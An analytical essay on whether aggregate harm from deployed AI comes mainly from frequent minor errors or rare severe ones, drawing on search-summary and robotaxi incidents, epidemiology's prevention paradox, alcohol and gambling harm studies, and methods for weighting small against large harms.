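# Whether most of the harm from deployed AI comes from frequent, minor failures

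## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer search queries, draft documents, write software and drive cars, and they make mistakes in all of these tasks. Most of the mistakes are small. A few contribute to deaths, serious injuries or large financial losses, and many researchers also worry about disasters that have not happened yet. People use these systems billions of times a day, so even a low rate of small mistakes produces a very large number of them. This is the basis for the argument that small mistakes together cause most of the harm, and that safety work on rare disasters neglects the larger part of the problem.

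Two cases show what the argument has to compare. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, and asked Google when Hogan had died. In its AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of the results page, Google answered that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared just below the summary. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports the case. Suppose Punwasi spent ten minutes sorting out the contradiction, which is a guess and probably too high.

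On 22 October 2026 a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California. The car was reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). If the software was at fault, a single failure killed a person. How many failures that each waste ten minutes of someone's time would add up to the same harm, and how many of them happen?

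### Failure, harm and severity

Deployed AI is AI in operational use, available to people in real-world settings. This wording follows the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence. Over 100 experts helped write the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

A failure is an output or action of such a system that is wrong, unwanted or unsafe, whether or not it harms anyone. This includes an invented court citation. It also includes a chatbot helping a fraudster write a convincing scam, since only the fraudster wants that output. It does not include a system that works as intended and puts a translator out of work.

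Harm is a loss to someone's life, health, money, rights or wellbeing, compared with what would have happened without the failure. There can be failure without harm. Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out, yet Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On that account these were near misses: failures that could have caused harm but did not. (They may not be over. As Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported, the US road safety regulator is now asking whether Waymo's software fix of 2025 worked.)

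Harm can also occur without an AI failure, even when an AI system is present. In June 2026, a runaway Tesla killed a grandmother in her own home, and people suspected the car's self-driving feature. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that federal investigators then found the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame. The same caution applies to the Vallejo death, where the software was running but did not necessarily fail.

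Severity is how bad a single harm is for the people it affects, regardless of how often it happens. The same kind of error can cause harms of very different severity. In July 2026 an AI Overview stated that Anna Mae's, a restaurant and bakery in Millbank, Ontario, would close permanently at the end of the month. Google's system had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois, according to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026). A searcher who believed the summary missed a lunch there, but the owner, who hadn't made the query, stood to lose customers. Counting only the harm to people who make the queries would miss harm like hers.

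### Adding it up

Exposure is the number of uses, users or miles over which failures can occur. A severity weight is a number that puts harms of different kinds on one scale so that they can be added; how to choose such weights is a hard problem in its own right. Aggregate harm is then the sum of all harms over a stated population and period, each multiplied by its weight. For failure types numbered *i*, with exposure *E*, failure rate *r* and average severity weight per failure *w*:

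**H = Σᵢ (Eᵢ × rᵢ × wᵢ)**

The weight for a type of failure has to be the average harm across all failures of that type, including harmless ones, which count as zero. Most search errors may well be harmless, because people notice the mistake or never act on it.

Take a made-up system that people use a billion times. It fails in two ways.

| | Mild failure | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 1 billion |
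| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Number of failures | 10 million | 100 |
| Average cost of one failure | $1 | $1 million |
| Total cost | $10 million | $100 million |

The mild failures outnumber the severe ones by 100,000 to one but account for only an eleventh of the harm. If the cost of a mild failure rose to $10, the two totals would be equal, and at $20 the mild failures would account for two thirds of the harm.

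So the answer depends on whether a trivial mistake costs $1 or $20 on average, which no one can settle by intuition. Ten lost minutes are worth $1 to a person who values an hour at $6, and $10 to a person who values it at $60. If only one mistaken answer in ten wastes ten minutes of someone's time, the average cost per mistake falls to $0.10 and $1 respectively.

However, the number of uses, here a billion, does not affect the answer. Both kinds of failure arise from the same uses, so doubling the uses doubles both totals and leaves their shares unchanged. Mild failures are 100,000 times as common as severe ones in this example, so they cause most of the harm if each does more than 1/100,000 as much harm as a severe failure. The scale of AI use, often the first thing people cite for the view that small failures dominate, shows that there are many small failures. It affects their share of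 the harm only if they come from products used far more than those that fail severely, as search engines are used far more than robotaxis.

Failure rates are easier to measure than the severity of failures. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, checked AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in February 2026 and found 91% of them accurate, The Star reported. Oumi did not measure how much the other 9% would harm the people who read them. More generally, Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. Multiplying exposure by failure rate can give a large number of errors, but estimating the harm also requires knowing how severe those errors are.

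### A claim about facts and a claim about priorities

The argument at the start combines two claims. The first is the factual claim that most of the aggregate harm from deployed AI comes from frequent, mild failures. The second is that safety work neglects this harm and should shift its priorities towards it. People tend to argue for the first claim and then treat the second as proved.

It also requires knowing where effort goes now and how much harm the next dollar of effort would prevent. Current effort includes the work of ordinary product teams, who have commercial reasons to fix errors that customers notice and may not call that work safety. If a mild failure in the made-up system costs $20, mild failures account for $200 million of harm and severe ones for $100 million. If $1 million of engineering would remove either 1% of the mild failures or half of the severe ones, the first option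 would save $2 million and the second $50 million. The factual claim is true in this example, but the money should still go to the severe failures.

If severe failures cause most of the harm but nobody knows how to prevent them, cheap fixes to common errors may still be the better use of the next dollar.

Permanence also complicates the question. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards. Some researchers therefore want to work on preventing unlikely, extreme outcomes alongside current harms. They could hold this view even if they accept that every harm so far has been small.

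### Which harm to count

"So far" matters because it separates realised harm, which has already happened, from expected harm, which is possible future harm with each outcome weighted by its probability. The two soon converge for common failures, but they can differ for years when failures are rare.

Suppose the made-up system, with mild failures back at $1, is new and people have used it only a million times. It has had about 10,000 mild failures, which cost $10,000 in total. The expected number of severe failures is 0.1, which at $1 million each gives an expected cost of $100,000. But there is about a 90% chance that no severe failure has occurred yet. In that case, all the realised harm would come from mild failures, even though severe failures account for ten elevenths of the expected harm. A million uses without a severe failure are therefore weak evidence about rare failures.

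Disputes about AI often come down to whether people are counting documented harm or expected harm. Bengio and colleagues separate risks that are already causing documented harm from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about where most of the harm lies if one adds up the documented harms and the other weights each possible harm by its probability.

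Gross harm is measured against the same system working properly, and net harm against life without the system, where people still misread web pages, get bad advice from friends and crash their cars. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test did not address whether users would have got better answers from traditional search results. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for a similar idea, the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

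The choice can change the sign of the result. If people using the older method made a $1 mistake three times in 100, the made-up system, which makes one in 100, has prevented 20 million mild mistakes, and its net mild harm is minus $20 million. Once some terms are negative, it makes little sense to ask which type of failure accounts for "most" of the total. The thesis is therefore best read as a claim about gross harm. Net harm is relevant to deciding whether to deploy the system at all, though a favourable total can still hide losses, since a system often hurts different people from those it spares.

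### Three claims that sound alike

Three statements about frequent and minor failures often pass for one another:

- Mild harms outweigh grave harms when one adds them up.
- Most grave harms occur among people at low risk, because there are so many such people.
- Minor failures warn of major ones.

Only the statement about sums is the thesis. The statement about people at low risk is the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox, which concerns who suffers the severe cases. A doctor could accept it and still think that mild cases hardly matter. In the made-up system, all 100 severe failures might happen to ordinary users making ordinary requests, but they would still cause $100 million of harm, compared with $10 million from the mild failures.

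Treating minor failures as warnings means using them to predict severe ones. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody adds nothing to aggregate harm, yet it may be excellent evidence that a child is in danger. Minor failures are then worth studying because they help predict severe harm, which is almost the opposite of the thesis. They can also be useless as warnings where the thesis holds. Wrong dates in search summaries might waste a great deal of time in total without helping anyone predict how an AI system would behave in charge of a power grid.

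The practical advice also differs. If mild harms dominate, developers should fix common errors because of the harm those errors cause directly. If grave harms arise mostly among people at low risk, safeguards should cover everyone, not just the few users marked as vulnerable. If minor failures are good warnings, developers should first record them, including those that hurt nobody.

### Who argues for what

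The harms under discussion vary widely. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks (such as damage to the labour market or to people's capacity to think for themselves). Malfunctions range from fabricated legal citations and medical misdiagnoses, which have already hurt people, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible. The 2026 edition of their report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, so it is a poor guide to the full range of everyday harms.

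Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that attention to vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents leads people to underestimate harm that builds up through daily use. This only partly supports the thesis. They do not rank such harm above existential threats, and they regard accumulation as more than a count of small failures, because repetition can change the effect of each answer. If they are right, the formula above is incomplete because it treats each failure separately.

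On the other side, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), warns that rare, severe events could come to account for most expected losses if little effort goes into controlling them. Its evidence includes a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits. If effort spent on preventing disasters is what keeps them rare, a low count of disasters is not a reason to reduce that effort.

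Some of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) link both kinds of harm to unreliable AI. They commented that unreliable systems cause widespread harm across deployments, and that catastrophe remains possible if fragile AI components underpin critical infrastructure without a fallback.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, separates harms by whether society can tolerate them. In October 2026 he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). He would not extend that tolerance to catastrophic risks or loss of control (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). One can hold that position without knowing which kind of harm is larger in total.

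## Why most cases can come from people at low risk

Even grave harm often falls mostly on people who are not at the greatest risk. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why in a 1981 paper on heart disease and a more general paper in 1985.

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) uses Down's syndrome as an example. In Rose's figures, a mother of 45 or over was about 50 times as likely as a mother under 30 to have a baby with the condition, but very few mothers were that old.

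| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

Mothers under 30 accounted for half of the cases because they had more than three quarters of the babies. Mothers aged 40 and over accounted for 13%, so even a perfect screening programme for them alone would have missed 87%.

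Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk. He reserved the term "prevention paradox" for a consequence of this, that a measure can do a population a lot of good but very little for each participant. Researchers on alcohol and gambling have since used the term for his first point, about cases.

Every case in the table is a case of Down's syndrome, so Rose could count cases without weighting them by severity. A mother at low risk is less likely to have a baby with the condition, but if she does, it is no milder. His figures therefore don't show whether many mild harms outweigh a few grave ones.

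### The high-risk strategy and the population strategy

Rose wanted doctors to ask why some populations have so much more disease than others, as well as why a particular patient fell ill, because the two questions can have different answers. He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men in the London civil service and among Kenyan nomads. It varied from man to man by about the same proportion in both groups, probably for mainly genetic reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. Knowing exactly why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another would not explain why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

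A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and protects them. In one trial, Rose's team screened about 20,000 male civil servants in London, picked out some 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them. The results were excellent, which Rose attributed to the men knowing they had a special reason to stop smoking. The strategy also directs limited money and staff to the people who need them most. But it leaves the cause of the disease in place, so every generation has to be screened again.

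A population strategy lowers everyone's risk slightly. Rose used data from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to calculate that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 mmHg would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

He thought that many diseases would continue to need both strategies, and that health services usually did not have to choose between them. But he thought the priority should be to find and control whatever raises the rate for everyone.

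### When the paradox holds and when it fails

Suppose a million people each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, and another 10,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 200. The large group has 100 cases and the small group has 50, although each member of the small group is 50 times as likely to become a case. If the risk in the small group were 1 in 50 instead, it would have 200 cases, and most cases would come from the people at high risk.

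The large group here is 100 times the size of the small one, so it has more cases only as long as the risk in the small group is less than 100 times as high. With *N* for the number of people and *r* for their risk, the low-risk group has more cases when:

**N(low) / N(high) > r(high) / r(low)**

In Rose's table, mothers under 30 had about four times as many cases as mothers of 40 and over. Their risk was only about a twentieth as high, but they had 78 times as many babies.

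In practice, people rarely fall into two neat groups. Risk tends to rise gradually with exposure, and whether most cases come from people at low risk depends on how steeply it rises. The alcohol researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog made this argument about drinking in 1999. *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries* (Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2013) summarises him as arguing that if risk rises in roughly a straight line with the number of heavy drinking sessions, most of the harm will come from low-risk drinkers, because they have most of the sessions.

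Suppose that out of 100 people, 90 drink one glass a day and 10 drink five. Together, the light drinkers have 90 glasses a day and the heavy drinkers have 50. If every glass adds the same risk, the light drinkers have 64% of the cases. If risk instead rises with the square of consumption, each heavy drinker has 25 times the risk of a light drinker, and the heavy drinkers have 74% of the cases.

When risk is proportional to consumption, a group's share of the harm equals its share of the drinking, so the low-risk group has most of the cases only if it does most of the drinking. If the ten heavy drinkers each had ten glasses a day, they would have just over half of the cases.

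Skog expected risk to rise in a straight line with drinking mainly for accidents and violence, and some diseases follow a different pattern. According to *Remembering the forgotten non-communicable diseases*, the risk of dying from liver cirrhosis rises exponentially with average drinking, so the same cut in consumption prevents more deaths among heavy drinkers than among light ones.

### Injuries and deaths from alcohol

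Rossow and colleagues tested the argument on injuries serious enough to bring people to hospital. Over twelve months in 2007 and 2008, they recruited 1,882 injured adults at the emergency department of a large hospital in Oslo. Of these, 534 had alcohol in their blood or said they had drunk in the six hours before the injury. For comparison, they used a telephone survey of 1,947 people across Norway. Both groups reported how often in the past year they had drunk enough to feel clearly intoxicated.

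The risk of injury rose almost linearly with how often people got drunk. Among those with usable answers, people who got drunk several times a month or more were 6.6% of the 1,692 drinkers in the survey but 41.6% of the 413 patients. They were therefore about ten times as likely as other drinkers to end up in the emergency department, but the other drinkers still had 58.4% of the injuries.

That majority depends on who counts as high-risk. Another 5.3% of drinkers got drunk once a month, and they had 13.1% of the injuries. If they also count as high-risk, the high-risk group becomes 11.9% of drinkers with 54.7% of the injuries, and low-risk drinkers no longer have the majority. On the other hand, only 53% of the people contacted for the survey took part. If heavy drinkers were the most likely to refuse, the high-risk group is really larger than 6.6% of drinkers, and its share of the injuries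 is less out of proportion to its size.

The injuries also count as alcohol-related even if drinking didn't cause them. A person who drinks a glass of wine and then slips on ice is counted, though they might have fallen anyway. Such coincidences probably make up a larger share of injuries among light drinkers than among heavy drinkers, which would exaggerate the paradox.

The results for deaths conflict. *Alcohol and the preventive paradox* (Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä, 2007) linked Finnish drinking surveys to hospital and death registers. *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada* (Sherk, Churchill and colleagues, 2024) modelled lifetime risk from surveys, sales figures, death records and medical studies. In both studies, most of the deaths were among the 90% of drinkers with the lowest average consumption. But *Modeling the impact of alcohol dependence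 on mortality burden* (Rehm, Shield and colleagues, 2013) estimated that heavy drinking causes 77% of net alcohol deaths among people aged 15 to 64 in the European Union.

| Study | Heavier-drinking group | Harm | Group's share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossow and colleagues, Norway | 6.6% of drinkers | Injuries | 41.6% |
| Poikolainen and colleagues, Finland | Top 10% of drinkers | Deaths | Men 36%, women 7% |
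| Sherk and colleagues, Canada | Top 10% of drinkers | Deaths | Men 44.7%, women 46.9% |
| Rehm and colleagues, European Union | 15.3% of men, 3.4% of women | Net deaths, ages 15–64 | 77% |

Part of the difference arises because the European estimate subtracts the deaths from heart disease and diabetes that alcohol is credited with preventing. *The potential impact of increased treatment rates for alcohol dependence* (Shield, Rehm and colleagues, 2014) reports that without this subtraction, the share due to heavy drinking falls to 67.2%. The size of the heavy-drinking group does not seem to explain the rest, since in the Canadian model the 13.6% of men who average more than 50 grams of pure alcohol a day account for only 47% of the male deaths. The estimates also cover different age ranges and countries, and perhaps assume different risk curves.

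Results can differ even within one country. Sherk and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian study in which the 12% of people who drank more than official guidelines advised accounted for 62% of the alcohol deaths. A large low-risk group doesn't guarantee that the prevention paradox holds, so it should be checked for each kind of harm and each definition of high risk.

How much people drink on average may also be the wrong measure of risk. *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O’Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 4,338 drinkers about harms such as fights, accidents and money trouble. Dependent drinkers were 7% of the sample and reported 27% of the harms. The 31% who never drank heavily in one sitting reported 14%. The rest, who were not dependent but had at least one heavy session in the year, reported most of the harms.

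Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996), in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, found that the paradox disappears when researchers look at how much people drank on the day they came to harm. Many of the people harmed drank moderately on average but had drunk a lot that day. A policy aimed at heavy drinking sessions would therefore reach people whom a policy aimed at heavy drinkers would miss.

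### Gambling and the problem of trivial harms

Gambling researchers disagree about what counts as harm, a problem alcohol researchers avoid when they count deaths. The gambling dispute is closer to the thesis about AI because it involves adding mild harms to severe ones.

Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, reviewed studies that group gamblers by their score on a questionnaire about gambling problems. They conclude that most of the harm falls on people below the level of problem gambling. In one study that compared wellbeing scores, low-risk gamblers accounted for 46.2% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers for 38.5% and problem gamblers for 15.3%. Another study covered 72 harms and found most of them among low- and moderate-risk gamblers, including serious ones such as losing a job or suffering domestic violence.

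Delfabbro and King, who also study gambling, object that trivial losses inflate these totals. If the threshold for harm is low enough, low-risk gamblers will always account for most of it. The most common harms on one widely used questionnaire are having less money to spend, having smaller savings and regretting the gambling, but buying a cinema ticket also leaves a person with less money to spend. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* (Raybould, Larkin and Tunney, 2021) reports that Delfabbro and King also object to lists that count behaviour such as chasing losses, which may lead to harm but is not itself harm.

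Some evidence supports them. Delfabbro and colleagues analysed answers from 554 gamblers and found that each group's share of the harm depended heavily on the threshold. A survey in New South Wales asked only about 21 moderate to severe harms, and problem gamblers had about half of them.

Browne and colleagues reply that researchers should drop the threshold and measure harm on a continuous scale, so that a small loss counts as small. They favour a health scale on which 1 is ideal health and wellbeing and 0 is a life not worth living. On this kind of scale, researchers in the Australian state of Victoria put the average loss at 0.44 for a problem gambler, 0.29 for a moderate-risk gambler and 0.13 for a low-risk gambler, so four low-risk gamblers together lose more than one problem gambler. Browne and colleagues also cite survey data in which gamblers who reported no harms were as well off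 as people who did not gamble, while those who reported even one harm had lower wellbeing and more distress.

This answers the complaint about thresholds, but it shifts the dispute to the figure of 0.13. Taken literally, that figure means nearly eight years of low-risk gambling harms a person as much as losing one year of healthy life. If the true loss were 0.013, it would take 34 low-risk gamblers to equal the harm to one problem gambler. Browne and colleagues accept that researchers still have to separate the effects of gambling from those of conditions that often accompany it, such as alcohol abuse. An error of that kind matters most for the largest group, because even a slight overestimate per person is multiplied by many people.

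The risk curve for gambling is uncertain too. In *Gambling consumption and harm*, Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023) found seven studies of its shape. Five mostly reported curves that rise exponentially, but some of these treated unequal bands of spending as equal steps. If one band runs from $0 to $10 and the next from $10 to $500, plotting them at equal spacing can make a straight line look like a steep curve. The two studies that corrected for this found straight lines or curves that flatten out.

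Even if harm from gambling is proportional to spending, most of it may not come from people at low risk. Kesaite and colleagues cite a study of player accounts in which people with gambling problems supplied over 70% of the revenue from online casino games. Under that assumption, they would also suffer most of the harm from those games.

### Objections to population strategies

Rose argued that doctors usually cannot tell who will fall ill, so they have reason to treat people at lower risk too. In a British heart disease project, the 2% of men at greatest risk, who had both risk factors and early signs of heart disease, had 12% of the heart attacks. But 78% of these men had no heart attack within five years. Rose, whose own risk factors were low, realised that coronary heart disease was still the most common cause of death for men like him.

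Risk prediction may have improved since 1985, but apparently not enough. *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy*, a 2023 review of heart disease and stroke prevention, interprets recent disease trends as a sign that risk prediction and control are inadequate. *Primary stroke prevention worldwide* estimates from preliminary calculations that high-risk strategies could prevent about 11% of strokes and cardiovascular disease events, and population strategies up to 50–90% within five years. This comparison favors population strategies, since it assumes that governments carry them out widely and well.

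Where the people at risk are easier to identify, targeting them can achieve a lot. Rehm and colleagues estimated that treating 40% of people with alcohol dependence in the European Union would prevent 13% of alcohol deaths among men, and would require treating only about 2% of all men. But Shield and colleagues concede that raising alcohol taxes is more cost-effective than expanding treatment.

Another objection is that population strategies do little for each person. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who praised Rose in a talk, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway and asked why the police were not going after boy racers instead. John does not think this reaction is simply irrational. People have moral reasons both to help those at greatest risk and to improve overall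 health, but sometimes they cannot do both, and arithmetic alone does not settle which they should choose.

A small risk can also outweigh a tiny benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 person in 1,000 each year. Rose argued that removing a harmful exposure, such as smoke or polluted air, is probably safe, but that giving a new drug to healthy people requires good evidence of safety first.

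People may also not bother with a measure that offers them almost no benefit. Governments can avoid this problem by changing products so that nobody has to make an effort. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (Capewell and Graham, 2010) gives the examples of Denmark, which banned industrial trans fats, and Finland, which halved the salt in processed food.

Such measures also ease the worry that population strategies widen inequality. Advice to eat better mainly helps people with the time and money to follow it, whereas reducing the salt in bread reaches everyone who eats bread. High-risk strategies have a similar problem because, as Rose noted, the people who turn up for screening are often those least at risk. But fairness can also be a reason to target, and Shield and colleagues defend treating dependent drinkers partly because these people are more likely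 to be poor or to belong to a racial minority.

### What one would need to know about AI users

Most people who use AI may well be at low risk, but this does not show that they suffer most of the grave harm. To find out, researchers would have to choose one grave outcome, such as serious injury after a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, and count the users and the cases at each level of risk. If low-risk users outnumbered high-risk users 1,000 to one, they would have most of the cases unless high-risk users faced at least 1,000 times the risk.

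Alcohol researchers can measure a drinker's level of risk in grams per day, but the right measure for a chatbot user is not obvious. It might be hours of use, the user's state of mind or the topic of the conversation. The research on drinking sessions suggests that classifying risk only by user could be a mistake. Someone who normally asks for recipes may one night ask about chest pain, and they are at high risk during that conversation.

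How risk rises with use is also an open question. If every answer carries the same small chance of causing serious harm, risk rises in a straight line with use. The line would flatten if experienced users learned to spot mistakes, and steepen if heavy users stopped checking.

Some of the people harmed by an AI system don't use it. Sherk and colleagues counted only harm to drinkers, so a similar count for AI would leave out the Ontario bakery owner and a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

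Researchers would also have to work out which cases the AI caused. People who ask a chatbot about symptoms are often ill already, and some of them would have come to harm whatever it told them.

If millions of people use the same model, comparing harmed users with unharmed ones may show who was most vulnerable but miss a flaw that affected all of them. Similarly, Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy people would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. To find such a flaw in a model, researchers would need to compare different models or different versions of the same one.

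## How to weigh many small harms against a few large ones

Rose can count cases, but needs a severity weight for each kind of harm to compare wasted minutes with deaths. Economists have methods for estimating these weights, but they work worst for the smallest harms. Some philosophers also think that no number of small harms, however weighted, could outweigh a death.

### Weights for ill health

Health economists measure gains and losses in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is as valuable to a person as a year in full health. A person can gain one by living an extra year in full health, or by avoiding a condition that would have taken away a tenth of full health for ten years (Voorhoeve 2018, *Balancing small against large burdens*).

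To find out how much of a healthy year a condition takes away, researchers ask people to make imaginary choices. In a time trade-off, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If the answer is eight, the condition has a burden of 0.2. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the condition and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. Someone who would accept at most a 20% risk of death also gives the condition a burden of 0.2.

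The Global Burden of Disease project compares illnesses using disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Much of the evidence for these weights comes from surveys that describe two imaginary people and ask which is healthier. The more often respondents disagree, the closer together researchers place the two conditions. Researchers then need other questions to place the conditions on the 0-to-1 scale, such as whether preventing 1,000 deaths does more for health than preventing a larger number of illnesses.

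Both methods assume that a condition is equally bad for everyone who has it and that ten years of it are ten times as bad as one. When analysts add up the results, they also assume that a burden of 0.1 for each of ten people is as bad as a burden of 1 for one person. This last assumption is a moral one, and surveys about how bad a condition feels cannot establish it.

Mild conditions are the hardest to measure. Many people would not give up any of their life to get rid of a minor ailment, so a survey that asks them to make this trade gives the ailment a burden of exactly zero. If the survey offers choices in steps of half a year out of ten, the smallest burden above zero it can record is 0.05. Asking which of two people is healthier can instead make a trivial difference look large, because almost everyone will agree that a person with a slight cold is less healthy than a person without one.

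In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by their cost per QALY. Capping a tooth came out above treating appendicitis that would otherwise kill the patient. After a public outcry, the state dropped the ranking.

One response is to give extra weight to people with severe conditions. A Norwegian committee proposed counting a QALY for someone with a large burden three times as much as a QALY for someone with a small one. But this only changes how many small benefits it takes to outweigh a large one. If treating appendicitis cost more than three times as much per QALY as capping teeth, capping teeth would still take priority.

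### Ten lost minutes and one death

Governments also put a money value on preventing a death, known as the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or from surveys about what people would pay for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this value for 2023.

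Economists estimate the value of time similarly, using wages and choices such as paying a toll to avoid a slow road. The department values personal time on local journeys at half of median hourly household income, or roughly $20 an hour. At that rate, the ten minutes Punwasi might have lost over Hulk Hogan are worth $3.33, so about 4 million people would each have to lose ten minutes to equal one death.

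| Assumptions | Ten-minute losses equal to one death |
|---|---|
| $13.2 million per death, $20 per hour | 3.96 million |
| Value of a death halved | 1.98 million |
| Value of time halved | 7.92 million |
| QALYs, with 40 healthy years lost and a burden of 0.05 for ten minutes | 42 million |

The last row compares the lost minutes directly with lost life. Forty years contain about 2.1 million ten-minute periods. If sorting out a search error takes away a twentieth of a person's wellbeing while it lasts (a burden of 0.05), it takes about 42 million errors to equal the death. The 0.05 is a guess, and a burden of 0.01 would raise the answer to 210 million. The choice of method matters this much because $3.33 values what people could have done with the ten minutes, whereas the burden covers only how unpleasant those minutes were.

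Very small losses make the total even less certain. If an error delays a billion people by ten seconds each, they lose 2.8 million hours, worth about $56 million, or equivalent to slightly more than four deaths. An analyst who leaves out losses too small to notice would count this harm as zero. A careful average has to include the few people who will miss a train because of the delay and lose an hour. Leaving out the loss seems reasonable only because hardly anyone else could have done anything useful with the ten seconds.

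The smallest weights therefore need the most care. If an AI system makes a billion errors with an average cost between one cent and one dollar, the total is between $10 million and $1 billion, equivalent to about 0.8 to 76 deaths. Official values of a death in rich countries differ by far less than this factor of 100. The dispute over how much a low-risk gambler loses was also about an error in a small weight.

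Researchers have not yet agreed on how to weight AI harms. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) notes that the curators of one incident database often give the same incident different severity ratings, and therefore ranks harms instead of scoring them. Rankings are easier to agree on, but they cannot be added up. People can agree that a death is worse than a lost hour without knowing how many lost hours are as bad as a death.

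### The argument that enough headaches outweigh a death

Even with perfect weights, it would remain to be shown that adding them up is the right thing to do. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. A small harm, such as a mild headache, is slightly bad.
2. Each further person who has a headache makes things worse by the same amount.
3. The badness of a death is finite.

If all three are true, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) defends this conclusion with a chain of smaller steps. Many mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, many sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on, until a large enough number of mutilations is worse than one death. The conclusion follows if every step holds and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

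Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step in the chain is false. The step involving death is the most natural one to reject, because death takes away everything a person has. But rejecting it implies that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds impossible to believe.

A better objection is that the badness of many small harms might have an upper limit. Suppose that no number of headaches could be worse than two sprained ankles. Enough headaches could still outweigh one sprain, but no number would outweigh three, so the chain would break even if death had no special status. Norcross needs the second premise to make every link hold for large groups as well as for single victims.

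The billionth headache hurts as much as the first, which is a problem for an upper limit on how much headaches can count in total. Voorhoeve reports a similar argument by Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll that if everyone's life is equally important, saving 101 people instead of 100 adds as much value as saving three instead of two. People may feel that each extra victim matters less, but this could be because they perceive large numbers poorly.

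Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Driving faster saves a great many people a little time each.

One objection is that drivers accept the risk and benefit from the speed. Norcross points out that the victims also include children who had no say, pedestrians, and people who breathe the extra pollution and may never go near a car. Another objection is that setting a speed limit only lets people die, rather than killing them. Norcross responds with the example of Fred, who can cure a whole town's headaches only if he catches a train, and would miss it if he stopped to save a drowning baby. Fred would only be letting the baby die, but hardly anyone thinks he should catch the train.

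This answer can also be used against Norcross. If people are sure that Fred should save the baby, perhaps they accept speed limits because the risk is spread across many people, not because they would trade a life for convenience.

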